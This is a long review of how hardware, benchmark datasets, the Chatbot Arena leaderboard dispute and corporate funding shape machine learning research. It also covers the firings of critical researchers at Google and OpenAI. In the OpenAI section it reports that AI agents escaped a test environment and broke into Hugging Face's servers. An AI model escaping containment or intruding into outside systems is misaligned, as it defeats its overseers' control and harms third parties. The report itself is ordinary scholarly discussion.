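Hardware can also determine which ideas look good. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary parts by 1989, including backpropagation, the standard way of training a network. But ordinary processors handle instructions largely one after another and fetch their data through a narrow channel, so they are slow at multiplying the large tables of numbers that neural networks use. GPUs, which companies developed for video games and film, do many simple calculations at once, but researchers only began to train neural networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats,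 and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Hooker thinks that hardware now favours neural networks at the expense of newer ideas. Capsule networks, for example, are designed to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together and to recognize the object when it is rotated. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on chips built for multiplying matrices. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for models that already have paying customers. Models based on unusual ideas therefore run slowly, and a researcher with a fixed budget can't train them for long enough to get a competitive score.

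The argument is weakest when it relies on what would otherwise have happened. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks may simply not be very good. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that a hardware lottery can also speed up progress, because researchers concentrate on approaches that already run well. Researchers also have some influence over chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, which would help create a market for that hardware.

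### Who supplies the datasets

The institutions that make popular benchmarks have a more direct influence, since they choose the task, the examples and the right answers. Koch and colleagues examined 43,140 uses of datasets recorded in Papers With Code up to June 2021 and found that more than half were of datasets introduced by twelve institutions.

They also measured how unevenly researchers use the datasets available for each task, such as face recognition. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60, close to the 0.63 for income in South Africa, the highest in the World Bank figures they cite. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020, though by less in language research.

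Many of the popular datasets were developed for other tasks. Only about 7.5% of papers on image generation used datasets developed for image generation. One reason, Bernard Koch said in the AIhub interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), is that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but need a widely recognized one to give the paper legitimacy.

The concentration is among elite institutions, mostly Western ones, but not necessarily among companies. The twelve institutions include universities as well as businesses, and governments also pay for datasets. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets had no funders other than companies, the US military or the Chinese government. One of the four was MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces that Microsoft withdrew after a controversy over privacy.

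Concentration also has innocent causes. Good datasets are expensive, and researchers need to use some of the same ones to compare their methods. Koch said in the interview that the study measured the risk of distorted progress and did not establish that any distortion was happening.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

An evaluation can use the same judges for every developer and still give some a better chance than others. Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, became the best-known public ranking of chatbots. A visitor asks a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

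*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once and published only the best result. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It found none from academic laboratories.

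Picking the best of several results raises a score even when the versions of a model are equally good, because votes depend partly on luck. To show this, the team entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where many of them work. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

They also found that companies were getting very different amounts of data. A company whose model appears in many contests collects many of the public's questions and can use them in training. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. In one experiment, when they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

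Arena, which runs the ranking, disputes much of this. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer may test as many versions as the system can handle. It said it had helped Cohere test nine versions, more than it had helped OpenAI or xAI test. It also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so a higher score there doesn't show that a model would do better with human voters. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes in the ranking that Arena runs.

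Arena and its critics, Singh and colleagues, give similar figures for open models' share of the data. Arena puts it at 40.9% and accuses its critics of leaving out open-weight models, but Singh and colleagues' estimates for open-weight models (29.7%) and fully open-source models (8.9%) add up to 38.6%. The two sides disagree about whether this distribution is fair. Arena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of these models.

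Arena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues describe a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. These can't both be right for the same simulation, because extra attempts should raise the best score. Arena points out that the gain depends on how widely one assumes the scores vary, and puts the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in.

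A rough calculation supports Arena's claim about the size of the effect. The best of ten random scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of around 10 points, so choosing the best of ten identical models would add about 15 points at first. Arena is less convincing when it dismisses the gap between the copies as statistical noise, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise.

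Versions of a model can also differ in quality. The team entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena rightly sees helping developers find their best version as a good thing. But a company that can afford to train 27 versions has 27 chances to find a good one, and permission to test many versions helps little if a laboratory can afford to train only one. Arena has promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. That should remove much of the luck, but developers with more versions to choose from will still have an advantage.

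### Would another yardstick have been better?

None of this shows that anyone chose these tests to favor large companies. Government funders introduced benchmarking, academics built ImageNet, and gamers paid for the early development of GPUs. Companies now have a reason to prefer tests that favor scale, which may explain why they keep using them, but not how the field came to adopt them. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and compute is "the path of least resistance", because some improvement is guaranteed.

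The evidence also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Dotan also worked on the Birhane study, Koch co-wrote both the history of benchmarking and the study of datasets, and Hooker co-wrote the Chatbot Arena paper. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had no authors in common.

Researchers have changed the test set to see whether the winning models change too. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) evaluated models on newly collected images, and in one comparison none of the top 13 moved more than one place. But *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites work in which the winner often depended on the choice of test set.

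However, the 2019 team changed the test pictures but not the training data. Their check therefore does not show which type of model would have won with a thousand training examples, which is what Dotan and Milli's argument is about. A better test would train every type of model with several amounts of data and compute and publish the whole curve. The Allen Institute for AI has proposed something similar, reporting accuracy as a function of the amount of computation used. Even then, neural networks would have the benefit of more than a decade of extra work.

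Evaluating methods on small datasets would also have favored some methods over others. In 2017, two researchers, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody had a good theory of why it worked. Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's pioneers, replied that sticking to methods because they have a theory is like looking for lost keys under the street light. One could make the same objection to sticking to methods because they work with little data.

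Judging methods by how well they perform with large datasets may even have helped people who have little data, because developers can train a network on a huge collection and then adapt it to a particular task with far fewer examples. A clinic with 1,000 recordings might do best by adapting a speech model that a large company trained on millions.

Dotan and Milli would object that the clinic then depends on the company. They borrow an example from the philosopher Kevin Elliott about golden rice, a crop genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which blinds or kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Even if the rice is cheap, they argue, farmers who adopt it come to rely on outside suppliers, whom they would not need if they grew local crops rich in the vitamin. This reliance is a real drawback, but how much it matters depends on how good the local alternative is. If a clinic's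 own model would be poor, it might reasonably prefer to rent an accurate one.

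## The argument that companies have captured the research community

Corporate capture means that a research community depends on companies so much that it serves their interests, or at least avoids challenging them. Many machine learning researchers rely on companies for compute, data, grants, jobs and conference funding, and critics argue that this makes them unlikely to oppose those companies.

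Companies can capture a research community in this sense without giving orders. Suppose a company grant pays the supervisor of the two students with the speech trick, a cloud provider has donated their computing time, and both students want an internship next summer. They consider studying how often commercial dictation software fails people with minority accents. But they would need recordings that only the company has, the results might embarrass a future employer, and the grant comes up for renewal in the spring. Lowering the error rate on a benchmark raises none of these problems. If thousands of students make the same sensible choice, the field ends up working on what companies want.

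### Why dependence might be enough

The best-known version of the argument is *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) by Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee. Whittaker argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute concentrated in a few companies, rather than from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Anyone who wants to study modern AI therefore has to deal with those companies, which gives the companies influence over universities as well as the technology. In a passage that Antonio Casilli shared on a mailing list, Whittaker calls the result "a web of conflicted relationships".

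Whittaker's history fits AlexNet, but it fits the Transformer less well because the Transformer was a new and more efficient design. Google researchers invented the Transformer, though, so this exception hardly weakens the claim that companies steer the field.

Whittaker compares the tech industry's position to that of the Cold War US military, which shaped what academics studied and punished some who dissented. The comparison is useful because a military funder seldom wants false results, but it wants to know much more about some subjects than others. *Capital and CHI* (2025) extends the idea of capture to research on human-computer interaction, though it offers a theory of how capture works without measuring it.

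According to Whittaker, companies also neutralize criticism by funding and promoting their weakest critics, often under the heading of AI ethics. They favor remedies such as "bias bounties", which pay people to find discriminatory behavior in a system, much as firms pay for reports of security bugs. This treats discrimination as an engineering fault and lets engineers decide when it is fixed. Companies may well do this, but the argument is hard to refute if firing a critic and paying one both count as capture. A testable version would have to predict, for instance, that researchers who take company money ask different questions from similar researchers who don't.

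*Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) connects capture to the pursuit of scale, based on the belief that AI progresses mainly through more data and larger models, and to the pursuit of general-purpose systems. Scale favors whoever has the most data and compute, and a company with a general-purpose system can compete for more of the market. If companies set the agenda, one would expect the field to define generalization and efficiency roughly as Birhane and colleagues found it does.

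However, a match between the field's goals and the companies' interests doesn't show which came first. AlexNet's creators were at the University of Toronto when they predicted gains from scale. Companies may have hired people who already believed in scale.

### Grants and what they select

The most provocative version of the argument, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), compares big tech with cigarette makers. It begins in 1954, when the popular press had linked smoking to lung cancer and demand for cigarettes was falling. Tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who safeguard public health, and set up a research council. By 1986 the council claimed more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

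Much of that research was good. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people who awarded it, usually lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They did fund research on other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. Their motives became public only through litigation in 1998.

Abdalla and Abdalla find that tobacco companies used research funding to look responsible, influence universities, influence what individual scientists studied, and find sympathetic academics who could speak for them. They then look for the same effects in computing. Their main evidence is a survey of the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They checked whether each professor had ever received a grant or award from any of fourteen companies. Birhane and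 colleagues later adopted the same list of companies.

| Professors at the four universities | Funded by big tech | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The percentages exclude the 44% of professors whose funding is unknown. The share for all computer science would be 29% if none of them had received company money and 73% if all of them had. For professors who write about AI ethics, the range is 39% to 71%. Even the low figures are substantial. But the share for ethics is the same as for AI in general, so there is no sign here that companies singled out the people who study their effects on society.

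When Abdalla and Abdalla also count past jobs, internships and funding during graduate school, the share among professors who write about AI ethics rises to 32 of the 33 with known histories. This measure is very broad, since a summer internship fifteen years ago counts as much as a large grant that pays for a laboratory today. Only the grant creates the kind of dependence the argument is based on. Abdalla and Abdalla think that repeated, pleasant contact with a company's way of seeing things makes people more likely to adopt it, though they don't claim that an old fellowship consciously biases anyone.

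Funding can also change a field without changing researchers' views or making them less honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already suit it and doesn't interfere in their work. As an invented example, suppose that 50 researchers study how to make large models more accurate, 50 study which people the models work poorly for, and each writes one paper a year. A company funds the first 50, who can now afford assistants and write three papers each, so 150 of that year's 200 papers are about accuracy. The funded researchers then get more of the professorships, train more of the students and review more of the papers, so the imbalance grows.

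Something like this happened in medicine. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recall that drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and that those scientists often became prominent because of the funding.

Readers could allow for such effects if they knew who had funded the research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships, while a search of OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's support. Most active researchers publish several papers, so one would expect more papers than recipients, although a student may hold a fellowship without publishing anything from it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found papers that list a company as a funder but declare no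 competing interests. They attribute this to lax habits rather than concealment, which is plausible in a field where company funding is so common.

### Jobs

The share of new PhDs in AI-related fields at US and Canadian universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues take these figures from a 2023 study by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which also found that the number of professors moving to industry had grown eightfold since 2006.

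A doctoral student who began around 2004 could expect most classmates to take jobs outside industry, often after interviews with professors. By 2020, the interviewer was likely to be a company researcher. Students know this when they pick a thesis topic, and so do supervisors who want their students to find work. But the 70% who went into industry include people hired by start-ups and other firms outside big tech, and these employers do not all want the same research. Higher pay and the shortage of academic posts would also have led many graduates into industry even if companies had no interest in shaping the field.

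Once most graduates leave, fewer people remain at universities to work on subjects without a commercial use. Some professors now divide their time between academia and a company. Faculty members at the Vector Institute in Toronto have included a serving vice-president of Google and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report that such joint appointments have become more common, though they give no figure for the growth, and that they have affected the culture of departments, the direction of research and the mentoring that students receive. A student may gain a lot from a supervisor with access to a company's computers, but will probably hesitate to propose a thesis that criticizes the supervisor's other employer.

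Industry supplied about a third of the Vector Institute's funding, and governments supplied most of the rest. Abdalla and Abdalla complain that the institute has said little about the ethical problems its funders cause, even though it employs well-known fairness researchers. They admit that the funding may not be the reason.

### Conferences

At least two big tech companies have been top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS every year since 2015, and more than five in some later years, according to Abdalla and Abdalla's count. FAccT, where Birhane and colleagues presented their study, received money from big tech companies in each of its first three years. People from companies also help run the conferences. Seven of the twelve members of the NeurIPS board in 2025 had corporate affiliations, as did its treasurer and secretary.

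Program committees and reviewers choose a conference's papers, so the board figure, though striking, doesn't by itself show that companies influence which papers are accepted. Company influence is easier to see in workshops, the smaller meetings that conferences host on particular subjects. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness had at least one organizer who worked, or had recently worked, for a big tech company. The exception, on AI in financial services, featured four heads of AI at large banks. Workshops usually have several organizers, so the criterion of at least one with a company tie is easy to meet.

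As an example of organizers' influence, Abdalla and Abdalla cite a workshop that Google researchers ran on federated learning, a way of training a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. The workshop dealt mainly with privacy in the sense of keeping data safe from attackers, and much less with privacy as a human right. Engineers can solve the problem of protecting data and measure their success, but it is harder to benchmark whether a company should be learning from people's phones at all. The workshop's focus is a small instance of the pattern Birhane and colleagues describe, in which a broad value takes on a narrow technical meaning. However, one would expect the same focus at a technical workshop, whoever organized it.

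Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues presented *Irresponsible AI* at a workshop of NeurIPS 2025, the conference whose board they criticize. They observe that AI researchers, themselves included, benefit from the situation through higher salaries, travel grants and the sponsors' free food and parties. Company money has not kept criticism out of the conference, but it may still affect how many people have the time and funding to develop it.

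### Data about a company's own products

Researchers who want to know how a platform or a chatbot affects its users often need records that only the company holds, whereas a biologist who wants to know whether cigarettes cause cancer can buy cigarettes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider this dependence the main difference between technology and other industries under scrutiny. Most of their examples concern social media, where the dispute is older.

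In the mid-2010s, social media platforms let researchers download a good deal of data. They restricted access after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track what was spreading on its platforms, and X told some academics to delete the data they had collected from it or pay $42,000 a month.

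Cooperating with companies has its own problems. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing program with Facebook, waited almost two years for data. After they had published several papers, it emerged that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no sign that the omission was deliberate. But outsiders had no other source to check the data against, and the company had little reason to hurry.

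Two studies involving Meta show how much can depend on an apparently technical choice. Researchers use p-values to judge whether a result could easily be due to chance, and a lower value is stronger evidence. In a study of the benefits of its platform for well-being, Meta treated results with a p-value under 0.1 as significant. A study of the 2020 election by Meta and outside academics found that taking people off the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 before the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes and 0.076 afterwards, so they reported no significant effect. Under the 0.1 threshold, the effect would have been significant. The correction is good statistical practice, and different teams did the two studies, so the difference need not be deliberate. But a company that can choose among several defensible standards can still end up with a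 literature that holds benefits to a looser standard than harms.

Independent researchers who study machine learning itself face a similar obstacle, because many leading models stay on company servers. They can score a model's answers, but they can't examine its training data or how it behaves when millions of customers use it. Restricted access therefore pushes them towards scoring answers, which the field already rewards.

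### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Companies have more direct power over their own researchers. In 2020, when Google was building large language models, Timnit Gebru co-led its AI ethics team. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argues that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, cost a lot of money, absorb the prejudices of the internet, and produce fluent text that readers mistake for a sign of understanding.

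Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and proposed discussing a leaving date if Google would not meet this and other conditions. In early December Google ended her employment immediately, which Gebru describes as being fired.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned and that Google had accepted her resignation. Dean wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias. Gebru's supporters answered that many papers had gone through the same process with a day's notice or less. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent to an internal group criticizing the company's record on diversity.

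Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Gebru for refusing to retract published work, but the paper had not yet been published. It appeared at FAccT in March 2021 and became one of the best-known critiques of language models, so the episode did not suppress it.

Dean's scientific objections could have been reasonable, since reviewers often ask for missing references. But they usually ask for them to be added, and a conference can judge a literature review without the employer's help. Later that December, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Google told researchers to consult its policy and public relations teams on sensitive topics, and in one case to "strike a positive tone". Those documents are stronger evidence of influence than the dispute over one employee, because they concern how Google handled research in general and do not depend on who was right in that dispute.

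### OpenAI and its safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

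OpenAI first said that the three researchers had broken its rules on confidential information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later, it called this a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company has not published the details. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spoke of a pattern of misconduct and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

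*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety oversight bodies, gives a different account. Korbak says that OpenAI's stated reason, given only verbally, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, after opening a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, so that people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. The letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept managers informed. All three deny leaking to the press.

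Both sides agree that the handling of information was at issue, and according to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. The three may therefore have acted in good faith and still done things that the company considered violations. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced a rule or used one as a pretext. Google gave a similar reason when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company.

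The effect on colleagues matters as much to the capture argument as the motive does. Korbak and colleagues write that the lack of a clear explanation has left employees guessing what is allowed, and they ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives took up the matter at the end of October and asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

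The letter also contains evidence against a simple story of capture. According to the letter, its writers could disagree openly at OpenAI until their dismissal, and the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. This suggests that OpenAI was not silencing everyone, although what it tolerates can evidently change.

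### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Abdalla and Abdalla chose the comparison with tobacco partly for its shock value. When they discussed their paper with other academics, many could not see how funding might sway research and trusted peer review to catch any bias. They reply that medicine has peer review too, and nobody in public health thinks it makes tobacco money harmless. This is a good answer because reviewers can find errors in a paper but can't make up for research that was never done for lack of money.

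Google once used the same reasoning to dismiss critical research by the Campaign for Accountability, arguing that Oracle, a rival, was paying for it.

The comparison with tobacco companies is weaker on intent. Courts forced those companies to open their files, which showed a plan. The evidence on big tech is limited to leaks and former employees' recollections, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove the companies intended to manipulate academia. They also concede that most people think big tech has done more good than harm, and that a recommendation algorithm's damage to democracy is much harder to demonstrate than a death from lung cancer.

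A more important difference is that technology companies produce much of the science themselves. Cigarette makers needed doctors to vouch for a product that doctors had not invented, whereas Google's researchers invented the Transformer, which people throughout the field use because it works. A university that refuses tobacco money loses some funding, but a computer science department that cut all its ties to companies would also lose colleagues, computing time and access to the systems it wants to study, including for critical research. For this reason, Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want a complete separation, although they are very worried about industry influence.

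Whether a company benefits from accurate research also depends on the topic. Cigarette makers stood to lose from accurate research on cancer. A company that sells dictation software wants to know its true error rate, because a model that only looks accurate will disappoint customers. It has less reason to welcome accurate findings about how well the software works for minority speakers, or whether the training recordings were collected with consent. The tobacco comparison is therefore most convincing for research on harm. Whittaker's comparison with the Cold War military fits research on performance, generalization and efficiency better, because a funder can choose most of the questions even when the answers are honest.

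## The case for the field's objectives and for industry leadership

People who defend machine learning's goals can admit that companies choose many of its research questions. They argue on scientific grounds that accuracy and generality are good aims for any science, whoever pays for it, and that public tests make it harder for researchers to overstate their results. They also argue on economic grounds that only companies can afford to build the best models, and that the public benefits when they do.

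### Scores that outsiders can check

In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading AI researchers, gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites this as an example of the promises early AI researchers made and came nowhere near keeping. Exaggeration became harder in the late 1980s, when the US defense research agency DARPA adopted benchmarks and scored researchers' programs on examples the researchers had not been given.

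A shared test can also show that no one's method works well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all the models did badly. Some researchers then asked whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. The contest can't settle that, because a bigger sample or information that nobody had collected might have improved the predictions. But a welfare office would want to know the result before buying software marketed as able to predict children's futures.

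In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) credits recent progress in AI to sharing data, sharing code, and holding public challenges with a leaderboard. A researcher in a field that does all three can rerun another team's experiment within minutes, change something, and post a better score.

Donoho tests the idea by looking at cases where one of the habits is missing. The $1 million Netflix challenge of 2009 had shared data and a leaderboard, but the teams did not widely share their code, so others could not easily build on their work. In much clinical research, only a few people are allowed to see the patient records. When researchers share data and code without a challenge, nobody has defined the problem, so there is no common score to compete on.

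On this account, performance matters as a goal because outsiders can check it. That would explain how AlexNet's creators won over a field that had looked down on their approach. Donoho also rejects the idea that big tech owns AI research, and regards that idea as a story that helps the companies' share prices.

The argument rests on long experience and on comparisons between fields, which may differ in other ways, such as how much it costs to run an experiment. One of Donoho's own examples also shows a weakness. Seurat, a software package for analyzing gene activity in single cells, had many competitors. Donoho looked at some and concluded that Seurat spread because it was the easiest to use. Soon a colleague reported that nobody would take an analysis seriously if it was done without Seurat. Easy sharing helps convenient ideas spread as well as good ones, and a large company can afford to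 make its tools very convenient.

### Why the rankings hold up

Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems thinks benchmarks should not have worked, because machine learning researchers put the test data online and competed on it for years. Statisticians recommend locking test data away, since people who repeatedly test models on the same questions will end up with models that suit only those questions.

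Hardt attributes the success of benchmarks to the fact that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. Popular models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, that more than 15,000 papers have used. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as unlike ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

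For a clinic, this means that a benchmark score of 90% is a poor guide to the accuracy it will get, but whichever of two designs does better on the benchmark will probably also do better on the clinic's own recordings. This also answers part of the critics' complaint, because it matters less that researchers chose their dataset out of habit if almost any other would have produced the same winner. However, ImageNot can't address Dotan and Milli's argument about the amount of data, because its makers deliberately matched ImageNet's size. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, which accepts Hardt's case, likewise limits it to models trained on the same data and compared on related tasks.

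Language models rarely meet that condition. Companies train them on huge amounts of internet text, so outsiders don't know which models were trained on questions like those on the test. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student may have crammed harder. One remedy is to train every model a little further on the same practice material before testing it. But if a company keeps its model on its own servers, outsiders need its permission to do this.

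Language models are also ranked on benchmarks that combine many tasks, and these rankings are less stable. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and the leaderboard averages their places. A leads with an average of 1.33, and B has 1.67. If two weak models then join, finishing between B and A on the third task and behind both on the others, A drops to fourth on the third task and its average becomes 2. B's average stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leaders.

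Hardt accepts the ethical objections that benchmarks can reinforce biases and that they serve industry's objectives and give large laboratories a structural advantage. Benchmarks can still be a good way to compare models even when large laboratories are best placed to score well on them.

### The record of general methods

The best-known defence of generality is Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI that general methods that make use of computing power have worked best by a large margin. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of most computer chess researchers, who had been trying to build in a human understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go some twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical methods beat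 programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced methods that searched for edges and other features chosen by people.

Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who plan for today's computers build human knowledge into their methods, which helps in the short term. Later the gains level off, and simpler methods running on much faster computers overtake theirs. On this view, researchers value generality and scale because methods without them were eventually outperformed.

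But a list of victories is not a fair sample. Donoho points to ideas that did more than faster chips could have, such as the fast Fourier transform, a procedure used to compress and transmit data. It reduces the work on n numbers from about n² steps to about n × log₂ n. For a million numbers, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion, or 50,000 times fewer.

Donoho also suspects that deep learning won partly because companies spent billions of dollars on it and assigned thousands of highly paid people to it. Other methods might have improved as much with the same backing, though nobody can know for certain. According to research he cites, a more efficient and more explainable design could have matched AlexNet's leap in 2012. Still, an accident of funding is unlikely to fully explain Sutton's pattern, which appears in several areas, including chess and Go, where methods based on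 human knowledge had the head start.

If Sutton is right, whoever has the most computing power will usually be ahead, even if everyone else can afford the same result a few years later. Donoho expected the companies' advantage to be temporary. Making models bigger improves them slowly, because error falls as a power of the resources used and the exponent is close to zero. With an exponent of −0.05, for example, ten times the resources would cut the error by only 11%. Donoho therefore thought that costs could not keep rising as they had, and that researchers who shared their work would catch up. So far the evidence is against this forecast, since companies still build nearly all the notable models.

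### Whether accuracy and scope are neutral

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes four stages at which values might enter science: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and applying the result. Almost everyone agrees that personal and social interests affect the choice of problem and the use of results. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether scientists can keep values out of the two stages in between. According to the value-free ideal, scientists should gather evidence and judge hypotheses with as little influence as possible from moral, political and personal values, though they may still use epistemic values such as accuracy and simplicity.

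The ideal of value-free science gives people grounds to object when politics distorts research. Nazi Germany condemned the theory of relativity because Jewish scientists had developed it, and the Soviet Union imprisoned the biologist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison, for theories of heredity that did not fit its ideology. The same ideal counts against tobacco and drug companies that bend research toward the result they want. Critics of corporate influence should therefore be careful about rejecting it, since it gives them one of their best arguments.

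The usual list of epistemic values comes from Thomas Kuhn, who in 1977 named accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Performance and generalization resemble accuracy and scope. Efficiency is not on the list, and novelty is at most loosely related to fruitfulness, so Kuhn's list covers only about half of what machine learning papers praise. Kuhn also wrote that these criteria work "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it". Two scientists who accept the whole list can still disagree about whether to fit data with a complicated curve that passes close to every point or a simple one that misses a few.

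The philosopher Helen Longino doubts that epistemic values can be separated from social ones at all. Even a seemingly neutral value such as consistency with accepted theories can favor a new theory that ignores women, if the accepted theories ignored them too. Longino's rival values include novelty, usefulness for human needs and the diffusion of power. Novelty is a political value on her list, while machine learning researchers treat it as a technical one, but they use the word differently. Longino means a break with accepted frameworks, whereas Birhane and colleagues found that machine learning papers mostly claim a new method or theoretical result.

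Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* applies this argument to machine learning. One of its illustrations is a sleeping drug that women's bodies process differently from men's. The drug's trials relied on the simpler assumption that everyone's metabolism works like a man's, so women took doses that were too high.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks that some of these arguments reach their conclusions too quickly. Data alone never determine which model to choose, because many models fit the same examples and disagree about new ones. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method does well on every possible problem, so a designer always has to make assumptions. Johnson and Ravit Dotan conclude that social or practical values must supply these assumptions. Sterkenburg replies that knowledge of the problem can supply many of them. To make a program that reads handwritten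 digits more accurate, for instance, its designer can assume that a 7 is still a 7 when it moves slightly to the left.

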